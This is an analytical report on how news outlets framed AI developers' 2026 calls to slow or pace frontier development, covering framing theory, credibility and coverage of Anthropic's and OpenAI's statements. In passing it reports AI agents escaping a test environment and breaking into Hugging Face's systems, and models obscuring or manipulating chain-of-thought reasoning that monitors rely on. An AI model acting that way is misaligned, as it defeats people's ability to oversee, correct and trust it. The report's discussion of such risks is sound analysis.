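# How News Media Frame AI Companies' Warnings About AI Risk, and How the Companies' Credibility Shapes the Response

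## Frames, credibility and the kinds of warning at issue

In 2026 several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, asked for their own industry to slow down. An early and widely read request was *When AI builds itself*, a June 4 post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for an initial public offering days before the post, and that a recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion. By mid-September the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

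Anthropic's stated reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. The speed of progress would then depend on computing power rather than the number and skill of human researchers, and people might lose control of systems they had not built and did not understand. Anthropic said this had not happened and was not inevitable, though Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software.

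Few readers of such a post can check its claim, and the company making it stands to gain or lose a great deal by how they take it. Usually the direction of a company's bias is easy to guess. A drug maker, for example, has reason to call its drug safe. When a drug maker asks for limits on its own drug, its motives are harder to judge. It may know something alarming, but it may also want to advertise how strong the drug is, or want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Many people will learn of the request only through a news report, in which a journalist has already decided which of these possibilities to put first.

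### Frames

Communication researchers call that kind of decision framing, though they have never agreed on one definition. The political scientist Robert Entman offered an influential one in *Framing* (1993), writing that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", or more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A writer who frames a story does up to four things: defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War. Reporters treated certain civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, the rebels' atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

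The same four functions separate three frames that a journalist can put on an AI company's call for a slowdown.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People may lose command of AI systems | Capabilities grow faster than safeguards | Carrying on at full speed is reckless | A coordinated slowdown |
| Commercial motive | A company exploits fear | Its sales, valuation or market position | The warning is self-serving | Discount the warning, and distrust any rules the company asks for |
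| Race | A rival may take the lead | Competition with China or with other companies | Slowing down alone is naive | Keep going, or slow only if rivals do |

Entman did not require an article to fill every cell in its row, and he gave as much weight to what a writer leaves out as to what the writer includes. A commercial-motive story may leave out whether the danger is real, and a loss-of-control story may leave out the stock offering. Entman also held that journalists can follow the rules of objectivity, include some contrary facts, and still leave most readers with a single interpretation. A sceptical professor quoted in the last paragraph of a long article about runaway AI probably does little to change how most readers interpret it.

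Researchers use the word framing for two different things. One is equivalency framing, which puts the same information into different but logically equivalent words. In the classic experiment, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 72% of subjects chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people from a disease, but only 22% chose it when the description said that 400 people would die. Two reports of a 2026 poll on AI leaders come close to a natural example. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, wrote that 65% said they did not trust even the best-rated executive, Microsoft's Satya Nadella. TechSpot called him the most trusted of the nine, at 35%.

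Emphasis framing means selecting different facts about the same subject. One report on Anthropic's June post might lead with the risk of losing control of AI, and another with the stock offering. Both facts are true, but they give readers different information.

Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) base a serious objection on that last point. In *The End of Framing as we Know it*, they argue that Entman's definition is too loose to have practical value, because it counts almost any difference between two messages as a difference of frame. If readers who learn of the stock offering believe the warning less, the framing may have swayed them, or they may have learned something relevant and drawn a sensible conclusion from it. It is hard to tell which happened from a study of emphasis frames. Cacciatore and colleagues want researchers to drop the general term and say which type of framing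 they mean.

Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, argues for studying both. Politicians and journalists choose which side of an issue to talk about as well as how to word numbers, so work on emphasis comes closer to real debate. Equivalent wordings are also not fully equivalent, since a speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, hints at her own view. This is a fair defence of the research, but the difficulty remains for AI warnings, where the disputes are nearly all about emphasis. A pending stock offering, for example, is evidence about a company's motives, so a reader who takes it into account has not necessarily been misled.

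### Credibility

How much the stock offering should count depends partly on what readers already think of the company. Research on persuasion divides source credibility, the degree to which an audience believes a speaker, into expertise, the audience's sense that the speaker is in a position to know, and trustworthiness, its sense that the speaker intends to say what it really thinks. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that identical articles changed more opinions when they were attributed to trusted sources than to distrusted ones. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of such research, also reports conditions under which high credibility makes a source less persuasive.

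A frontier developer has a clear claim to expertise because it runs its models before anyone else does and alone holds the records of what they do for its own staff. Only Anthropic, for example, could have produced the figure for Claude's share of its code. But this access also makes trust more important, because outsiders can't check the figure without going through the company.

Survey evidence suggests that the public judges competence and trustworthiness separately, although the clearest measurement is of AI scientists, not companies. In February 2025, Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked a national sample of American adults to rate AI scientists from 1 to 5 (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025). The average was 3.65 for competence and 2.97 for trustworthiness, just below the midpoint. Scientists in general scored 3.91 and 3.56, so AI scientists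 trailed more than twice as far on trustworthiness as on competence.

Companies may well do worse on trust. Anthropic (2026) published a late-2025 survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest share for any institution listed, compared with 43% for independent experts. In the CNBC poll of 18- to 34-year-olds, about three-quarters distrusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic nevertheless ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible companies in a poll that Axios (2026) ran with Harris in the spring.

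None of these questions directly measures whether people believe AI companies' warnings. A person can oppose letting AI companies decide how society uses AI and still believe them when they report a danger, much as someone might believe a tobacco company's admission that smoking kills without wanting it to write health policy. Low trust in AI companies to make such decisions is well documented, but it is less clear whether that distrust extends to their warnings.

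### Four kinds of statement

The kind of statement a company makes also matters. News reports often fail to distinguish between a warning, a request for regulation, an offer to slow down if others do, and a unilateral commitment, but a reader may have good reason to accept one of these from a company and reject another.

A warning is a claim about the world, and whether it is true doesn't depend on who makes it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, warns that AI capabilities may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories' employers give up nothing directly when their employees make this claim.

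A company that requests regulation asks a government to bind the whole industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent testing of the most capable models, with government power to block or recall dangerous ones. The standard worry about such requests is regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own benefit. A company could be right about the danger and still propose the rules that suit it best. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complex certification process would require, while most start-ups do not.

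In its June post, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. If he is right, the offer committed Anthropic to almost nothing. But Anthropic gave a respectable argument for the condition, that one company stopping alone mainly changes who is in front. An insincere company could have made the same offer, so the offer alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere.

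A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its rivals do. It is the easiest of the four to check, and perhaps for that reason companies are most easily caught abandoning it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Stopping is stronger evidence than promising to stop. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of September that two leading companies had paused training amid a wave of hacks by rogue AI agents. It added that the two seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow so much that they lost customers.

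Blurring these statements can mislead readers. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", but the post had asked for the option of a pause and attached conditions to the company's own participation. Readers who take Fortune's phrase at face value will suspect hypocrisy when Anthropic releases a new model, even though nobody has met the post's conditions. In July Fortune (2026) described *Pacing the Frontier* more precisely, as a request for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". *Pacing the Frontier* combines a warning with a request to the American government and does not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

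### Pause, slowdown and pacing

The terms for the remedy also differ. A pause temporarily stops the development of more capable models, while a slowdown only reduces the rate of improvement. "Pacing" is the companies' own term from 2026 for a slowdown that lets safety work keep up while training continues. Amodei used it in a September essay. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the essay urged companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and governance.

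A pause and a slowdown can have very different effects. According to Anthropic's June post, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the faster rate, task length grows eightfold in a year ($2^{12/4} = 8$). If a slowdown restored the earlier rate, task length would still more than triple in a year ($2^{12/7} \approx 3.3$). During a pause, it would stay about the same.

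A pause is also easier to define, since developers either are or are not training more capable models, although Anthropic noted that training runs are easy to conceal. Defining a slowdown requires an estimate of how fast progress would otherwise have been. Pacing also requires a judgement about whether safety work has kept up, and the term has no numerical definition so far, so two companies could endorse it with very different speeds in mind.

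### What each kind of evidence can show

The companies' own texts show what each company asked for and on what conditions, but they are poor evidence of motive. A handful of news reports can illustrate a frame but cannot show how common it is. To measure that, researchers code large samples of articles. Entman warned that coders who simply tally positive and negative statements treat them all as equally prominent and can misjudge the message that most readers take away. Even a perfect count would not show how the coverage affects readers, because readers bring their own ideas to a text.

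Theories of signalling describe the conditions under which an interested speaker deserves belief, but they don't establish whether AI companies meet those conditions. The companies' conduct provides some evidence. A kept promise that cost money is good evidence of sincerity, whereas a broken one may reflect bad faith, pressure from competitors or a real change of mind. The experts, rivals and officials who respond in public offer arguments worth weighing, but many have stakes of their own, and the people journalists quote are not a representative sample of any group.

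Polls measure opinion across a whole population, but the wording of the questions partly shapes the results. Entman cited research on American attitudes to AIDS, in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A question about slowing AI for safety and one about falling behind China could easily draw conflicting answers in the same way. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers decide who reads which version of a text and whose name appears on it. But their subjects typically read a short text once, on request, while people who follow AI news may see all three frames in a week, from outlets they chose.

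## What the AI companies asked for between 2023 and 2026

The first prominent request for a pause came from outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

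All three did sign a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released that May. It listed the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warning included no request, and a laboratory head could sign it without changing anything about the next training run.

### January to June 2026

In January 2026 Amodei was still asking for measures other than a slowdown. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". According to Semafor, he thought that world-transforming AI could be two years away, and feared that AI systems might seize power, that autocratic states would use them for repression, or that individuals would use them to make biological weapons. He wanted controls on exporting advanced chips to China,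 which would slow development only there, as well as research into safe AI and transparency rules for developers.

In the first four days of June, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation, and Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock offering and published *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic probably filed between June 1 and June 3, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The Decoder dates the filing to early June, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) dates it to the days before the June 4 post.

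The two companies described the same development and drew different conclusions from it. OpenAI reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which it dated June 2 and posted a day later. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the paper arrived the day after a White House executive order on AI and in a week when Altman was meeting congressional leaders.

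OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a three-part remedy. Congress would base a national framework on the safety laws that states had begun to pass. CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards and testing, would become the government's main institution for frontier safety. Agencies across government would prepare for threats to national security and public safety.

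None of the three parts calls for a slowdown. OpenAI came closest when it said that societies will "need ways to shape the trajectory of AI development", a remark the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In an earlier post, OpenAI wrote more directly that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems neared recursive self-improvement.

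*When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, called for a way to slow AI development, or at least for someone to start building one. Anthropic's internal data prompted the request. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the paper said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Anthropic had also given Claude agents an open AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in a week, while the agents closed 97% of it. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

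Favaro and Clark were specific about what the option of a slowdown or pause would take:

- Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.
- The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes.

They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify such things, but conceded that such regimes took decades to build and that there would not be that much time with AI. Anthropic committed to researching verification and organising discussions with policymakers, civil society and other developers. Its own conditional promise to slow down depended on checks that nobody could carry out in June.

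Amodei asked for something more immediate the same month. He was prompted by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities had, he thought, made the risks undeniable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for models above a threshold of computing power, with the government able to block releases. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

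A blocked release delays a product, but the developer can keep training the next model. Amodei acknowledged that AI might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than an aeroplane, and that stricter rules might then be necessary, but for now, he wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

By mid-June, OpenAI had moved closer to the Anthropic Institute's position. Tokenfeed, a news site that covers AI with some sarcasm, reported that OpenAI had published a post calling for an international body with the power to slow frontier development. In the same post, OpenAI listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals.

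### The employees' letter of July

In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28. Nolan (2026) connected the two in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writing that the breach appeared to have caused widespread alarm inside the laboratories. The signatories did not mention the breach in the letter, and instead cited leading companies' belief that they might be close to automating AI research.

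They wanted American support for an international effort to build tools for pacing, but they did not want a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

A July 28 copy of the list for *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count by company, with 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including DeepMind. These were about 10%, 3% and 2%, respectively, of each company's staff listed on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing, although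 Le360 included it among the signatories' employers two days later.

These are small shares of the workforce, but a good part of the signers were senior. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

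They signed as employees, but that distinction means little when a chief executive signs, and it meant even less once Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the letter. Anthropic said it supported the petition and cited its own June research. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that pacing might become necessary "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the "need" to pace development with White House officials. At those two companies, at least, the employees who signed were therefore not defying management.

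### OpenAI in September

In September, senior people at the companies began asking for a slowdown, after asking in July for the means to carry one out. Pachocki (2026) gave the most technical reason in *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6. OpenAI's main method for checking whether a model behaves well for the right reasons is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there.

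Pachocki reported that monitoring models' written reasoning was becoming less useful. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which the company has to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing it down. He expected the level of confidence in monitoring to limit progress more and more, and he did not think any laboratory had done enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

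He thought the strongest argument on the other side was that defenders will need very capable AI to protect infrastructure against other people's AI, but he did not think this justified racing. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared "safety bars", minimum standards for further development that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but did not define when this would be needed. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to remain at the frontier.

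OpenAI's policy staff had been making a milder case. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, written in July by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2026), welcomed state safety laws as the groundwork for a national standard and then a global framework under American leadership. OpenAI's September policy post still supported a national standard, but it also called on governments to establish common ways of measuring progress and shared safety bars "for when and how development should slow or stop". If a developer could not meet a bar without slowing the growth of capabilities, meeting the bar should take priority. The company also asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what a model can do, with common testing and independent assessment.

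The word "stop" is stronger than anything Amodei proposed that month. Its practical effect would depend on the thresholds governments set, which OpenAI left them to decide.

On September 11, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). His offer depended on competitors slowing down too, whereas under Pachocki's formula OpenAI might hold back alone if its safety work fell behind.

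### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

Amodei published his essay the next day, September 12. Earlier that week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Amodei gave two other reasons for writing.

One was the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In June, his company, Anthropic, had said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. He now said that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

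The other was the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but Amodei thought this was because the agents had limited capabilities, and that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said that less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

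Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. Studying the alignment of those models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong. He believed that even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them well.

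His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Amodei named METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a candidate. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

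Resident evaluators are meant to build trust by seeing records that otherwise only the company can see, including what it leaves out of its publications. Anthropic already published risk reports and model documentation running to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He considered resident evaluators the key step because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. He committed Anthropic to having them whatever other companies did, and he wanted governments to require the same of its competitors.

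**Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, had named antitrust law as one of the difficulties, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look much like a cartel.

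**Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Only the first step was a unilateral commitment, and it does not slow development by itself. An evaluator working at Anthropic might discover that a model is unsafe or that the company has broken a promise, but Amodei did not commit to a slower pace that the evaluator could verify. The slowing depends on the second and third steps, which need competitors and governments to act. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that a coordinated version would give developers time for safety work while keeping their commercial advantage and America's lead.

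*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described Amodei as writing in a personal capacity. That description fits his argument better than his commitment on evaluators, which he made in Anthropic's name.

Musk replied that "Dario is right". Altman publicly endorsed the idea by September 14, saying that shifting focus to safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). He had told his staff much the same on September 11, before the essay appeared, so his support was not simply a reaction to it.

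Anthropic was still preparing its stock offering at that point. On September 17, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning all the revenue it could conceivably compete for. It had also been profitable for two consecutive quarters and, in his view, was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow.

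### The November essay

Anthropic's share offering was public knowledge by November. The company disclosed its third-quarter results in a securities filing on November 2 and amended its S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public, on November 10.

That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believed developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

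This fits poorly with the June post, in which Favaro and Clark wanted the option of a temporary pause and expected Anthropic to join a verified one. "Undesirable" is a stronger word than the June conditions suggest, and Amodei did not limit it to pauses that one company undertakes alone. He may have meant an open-ended halt, though, and someone can want the option of a pause and still hope never to use it.

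He was no less keen on a slowdown, and he now wanted much of it in law. He proposed five principles for American legislation:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Models would have to go through testing and auditing.
3. Developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would provide for pacing the frontier more generally.

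The third principle would require Anthropic's competitors to take a step that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had backed similar steps across the industry. The fourth principle responds most directly to Amodei's first worry in September, because it addresses the point at which AI systems could build their successors without people.

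Two of Amodei's other requests bear on whether the law would favor large developers at everyone else's expense. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, and said that complying with the new law should not protect them from lawsuits. A company that wanted only light, uniform rules would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. On China, he wanted cooperation on safety while the United States maintained its chip export controls, much as he had in January.

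### The calls side by side

| Date and text | Who would have to act | What would slow | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, pause letter | All AI laboratories, or else governments | Training beyond GPT-4 | None, for at least six months |
| May 2023, extinction statement | Nobody in particular | Nothing | None |
| January 2026, Amodei | Democratic governments | China's access to advanced chips | None for American developers |
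| June 2, OpenAI blueprint | Congress and federal agencies | Nothing directly | None |
| June 4, *When AI builds itself* | Leading developers in several countries | Frontier development, perhaps to a temporary stop | Each can verify that the others have slowed |
| July 28, *Pacing the Frontier* | The American government, with other countries | Nothing yet | Build the tools now, use them if necessary |
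| September 6, Pachocki | Developers first, then auditors and governments | Scaling of models | Until shared safety bars exist |
| September, OpenAI policy post | Governments, including Congress | Growth in capabilities, possibly to a stop | A developer cannot otherwise meet a safety bar |
| September 11–14, Altman | OpenAI and other leading developers | Frontier development | Other laboratories slow down too |
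| September 12, Amodei, step 1 | Each frontier developer | Nothing directly | None for Anthropic |
| September 12, Amodei, steps 2 and 3 | Developers and governments together | The rate at which capabilities improve | Legal support, then verification abroad |
| November, Amodei, Part 2 | Congress | Progress towards full recursive self-improvement, and the frontier generally | Congress passes a law |

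## How news reports presented the calls for a slowdown

Anthropic's June 4 post was hard to summarise in a headline because the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, under conditions that nobody could yet meet. Many outlets reported on the same text within a day or two, so their reports show what journalists kept and what they dropped. The seven reports compared here illustrate sharply different treatments, but they are not a representative sample and cannot show which treatment was most common.

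### Seven reports on one post

The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) sent its clients one of the starkest versions. Pigman opened *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* by writing that Anthropic had suggested a global pause as "the latest models are beginning to show signs they could escape human control". Anthropic reported no such signs in the post. In the closest passage, Favaro and Clark imagined a future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as those models build their successors, "until we lose control of them". AFP's headline also dropped the word "frontier", so Anthropic seemed to want a halt to all AI development. Later in the article, Pigman described the conditions accurately and quoted Anthropic's remark that "we are not there yet".

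The Associated Press (AP), an American agency, was more careful. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran its article as *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, with a headline that ended "if risks grow". The wording is clumsy but close to what Anthropic asked for. For a contrasting view, AP used OpenAI's argument that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. A hurried reader could mistake this for a reply to Anthropic's post, but OpenAI had published it the day before. AP's other outside source, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, spoke mostly about his team's research on an AI "worm" that spreads between computers.

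Semafor covered the post in three paragraphs. It reported that Anthropic "called for a slowdown in global AI development" but left out the conditions, the stock offering and any critics. IBTimes UK's headline, *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*, could suggest that a pause had begun and had frightened people. The article quoted only Anthropic, but it explained fairly well that a slowdown would have to be coordinated.

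The other three outlets gave more space to doubts. Scientific American put critics in its headline and noted in the line below that Anthropic wanted a coordinated slowdown only if models began building their own successors. Giansiracusa told the magazine, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train". Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) opened with the filing for a stock offering, then described a slowdown in "the very technologies that have been minting cash for the company". Nolan wrote in Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) that the timing was "raising some eyebrows".

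| Report | Headline verb | Conditions | Anthropic's stock offering | Who answers Anthropic | Leading frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP, by Pigman | "calls for" | In the article | Absent | Unnamed critics in industry and the White House | Loss of control |
| AP, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | "urges" | In the headline and article | Late | OpenAI, from an earlier document | Loss of control |
| Semafor | "called for" (first sentence) | Absent | Absent | Nobody | Loss of control |
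| IBTimes UK | "sparks alarm" | In the article | Absent | Nobody | Loss of control |
| Scientific American | "warns" | Below the headline and in the article | Late | Giansiracusa and Riedl | Feasibility, then motive |
| Bloomberg Law | "bets" (of capitalism) | Second paragraph | First sentence | Unnamed critics | Commercial motive |
| Fortune, by Nolan | "warns" and "urges" | In the article | First paragraph | David Sacks, from earlier remarks, and unnamed observers | Loss of control in the headline, then motive |

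Six of the seven outlets reported Anthropic's conditions somewhere in their coverage, which is more than the headlines suggest. The exception, Semafor, ran only three paragraphs. AFP's headline made the request seem much simpler than it was. Lack of space only partly explains this, since The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, is one word longer than AFP's and includes two of the conditions as well as the word "frontier".

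The choice of verb also determined whether a headline presented a warning or a request. On the day of the post, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) led with the prediction and left the pause out of the headline. A headline with "calls for pause" leads with the pause and leaves out the prediction. Readers might believe the prediction and reject the pause, or the other way round, so the two headlines give them different grounds for judging Anthropic.

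The reports differed most in how they treated Anthropic's stock offering. Bloomberg and Fortune opened with it, AP and Scientific American mentioned it later, and the other three left it out. AFP mentioned only Musk's offering. Pigman thought Musk might dislike the idea of a pause because SpaceX, which owns xAI, was about to go public. Bloomberg and Fortune write for people who follow companies, and those readers would want to know about an offering near $1 trillion whatever Anthropic had said about safety, so mentioning it early doesn't necessarily imply a judgment about Anthropic's sincerity.

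The Wall Street Journal published one of the more balanced accounts, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The reporters wrote that Anthropic wanted leading laboratories to "weigh slowing the pace of development", which is an accurate summary for so few words. They covered the offering and noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue was on track to reach $50 billion by the end of June, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. They also quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who found in the post "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Most of the shorter reports left out the possibility that the post was both commercially motivated and sincere.

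### How one agency's wording travels

News agencies sell their articles to other outlets, which can shorten them, give them new headlines or print them unchanged. Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper, Channels TV in Nigeria and TechCentral.ie in Ireland all ran AFP's article under its original headline. So did the Jakarta Post in Indonesia, which credited Pigman, and the Philippine news site Philstar. The Philippine Daily Inquirer changed only one word of the headline, from "of" to "in". News Times, another Nigerian outlet, used a softer verb in its headline, *Anthropic suggests pause of global AI development, warning that 'human role narrowing'* (2026). It may have taken the verb from AFP's first sentence.

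All seven articles kept the statement that the latest models were showing signs of escape, but they count as a single decision to lead with loss of control.

The Jakarta Post's copy of the AFP story lacks the passages on Musk and on a BBC interview with Clark, either because an editor cut them or because AFP had sent out an earlier version. It therefore doesn't mention anyone's stock offering, but it does include AFP's paragraph on critics who accused Anthropic of using safety as a pretext to slow its rivals.

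The claim about escaping models changed again when Good Morning America attributed it to Anthropic. AFP had made the claim without attributing it to anyone. The caption to *Anthropic urges pause in AI development, says industry needs 'brake pedal'* (2026) presented it as something Anthropic was "saying", in words so close to AFP's that the caption almost certainly derives from AFP's text. Viewers who later discovered that the post contains no such claim might reasonably have decided that Anthropic exaggerates, although the sentence came from AFP.

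The same AP article also ran under different headlines. The version in Philadelphia used "if risks grow", while The Durango Herald's *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development as risks grow* (2026) presented the growing risk as a fact. "If" fits Anthropic's request for a mechanism to have ready, but "as" is also defensible because Anthropic did think the risks were increasing.

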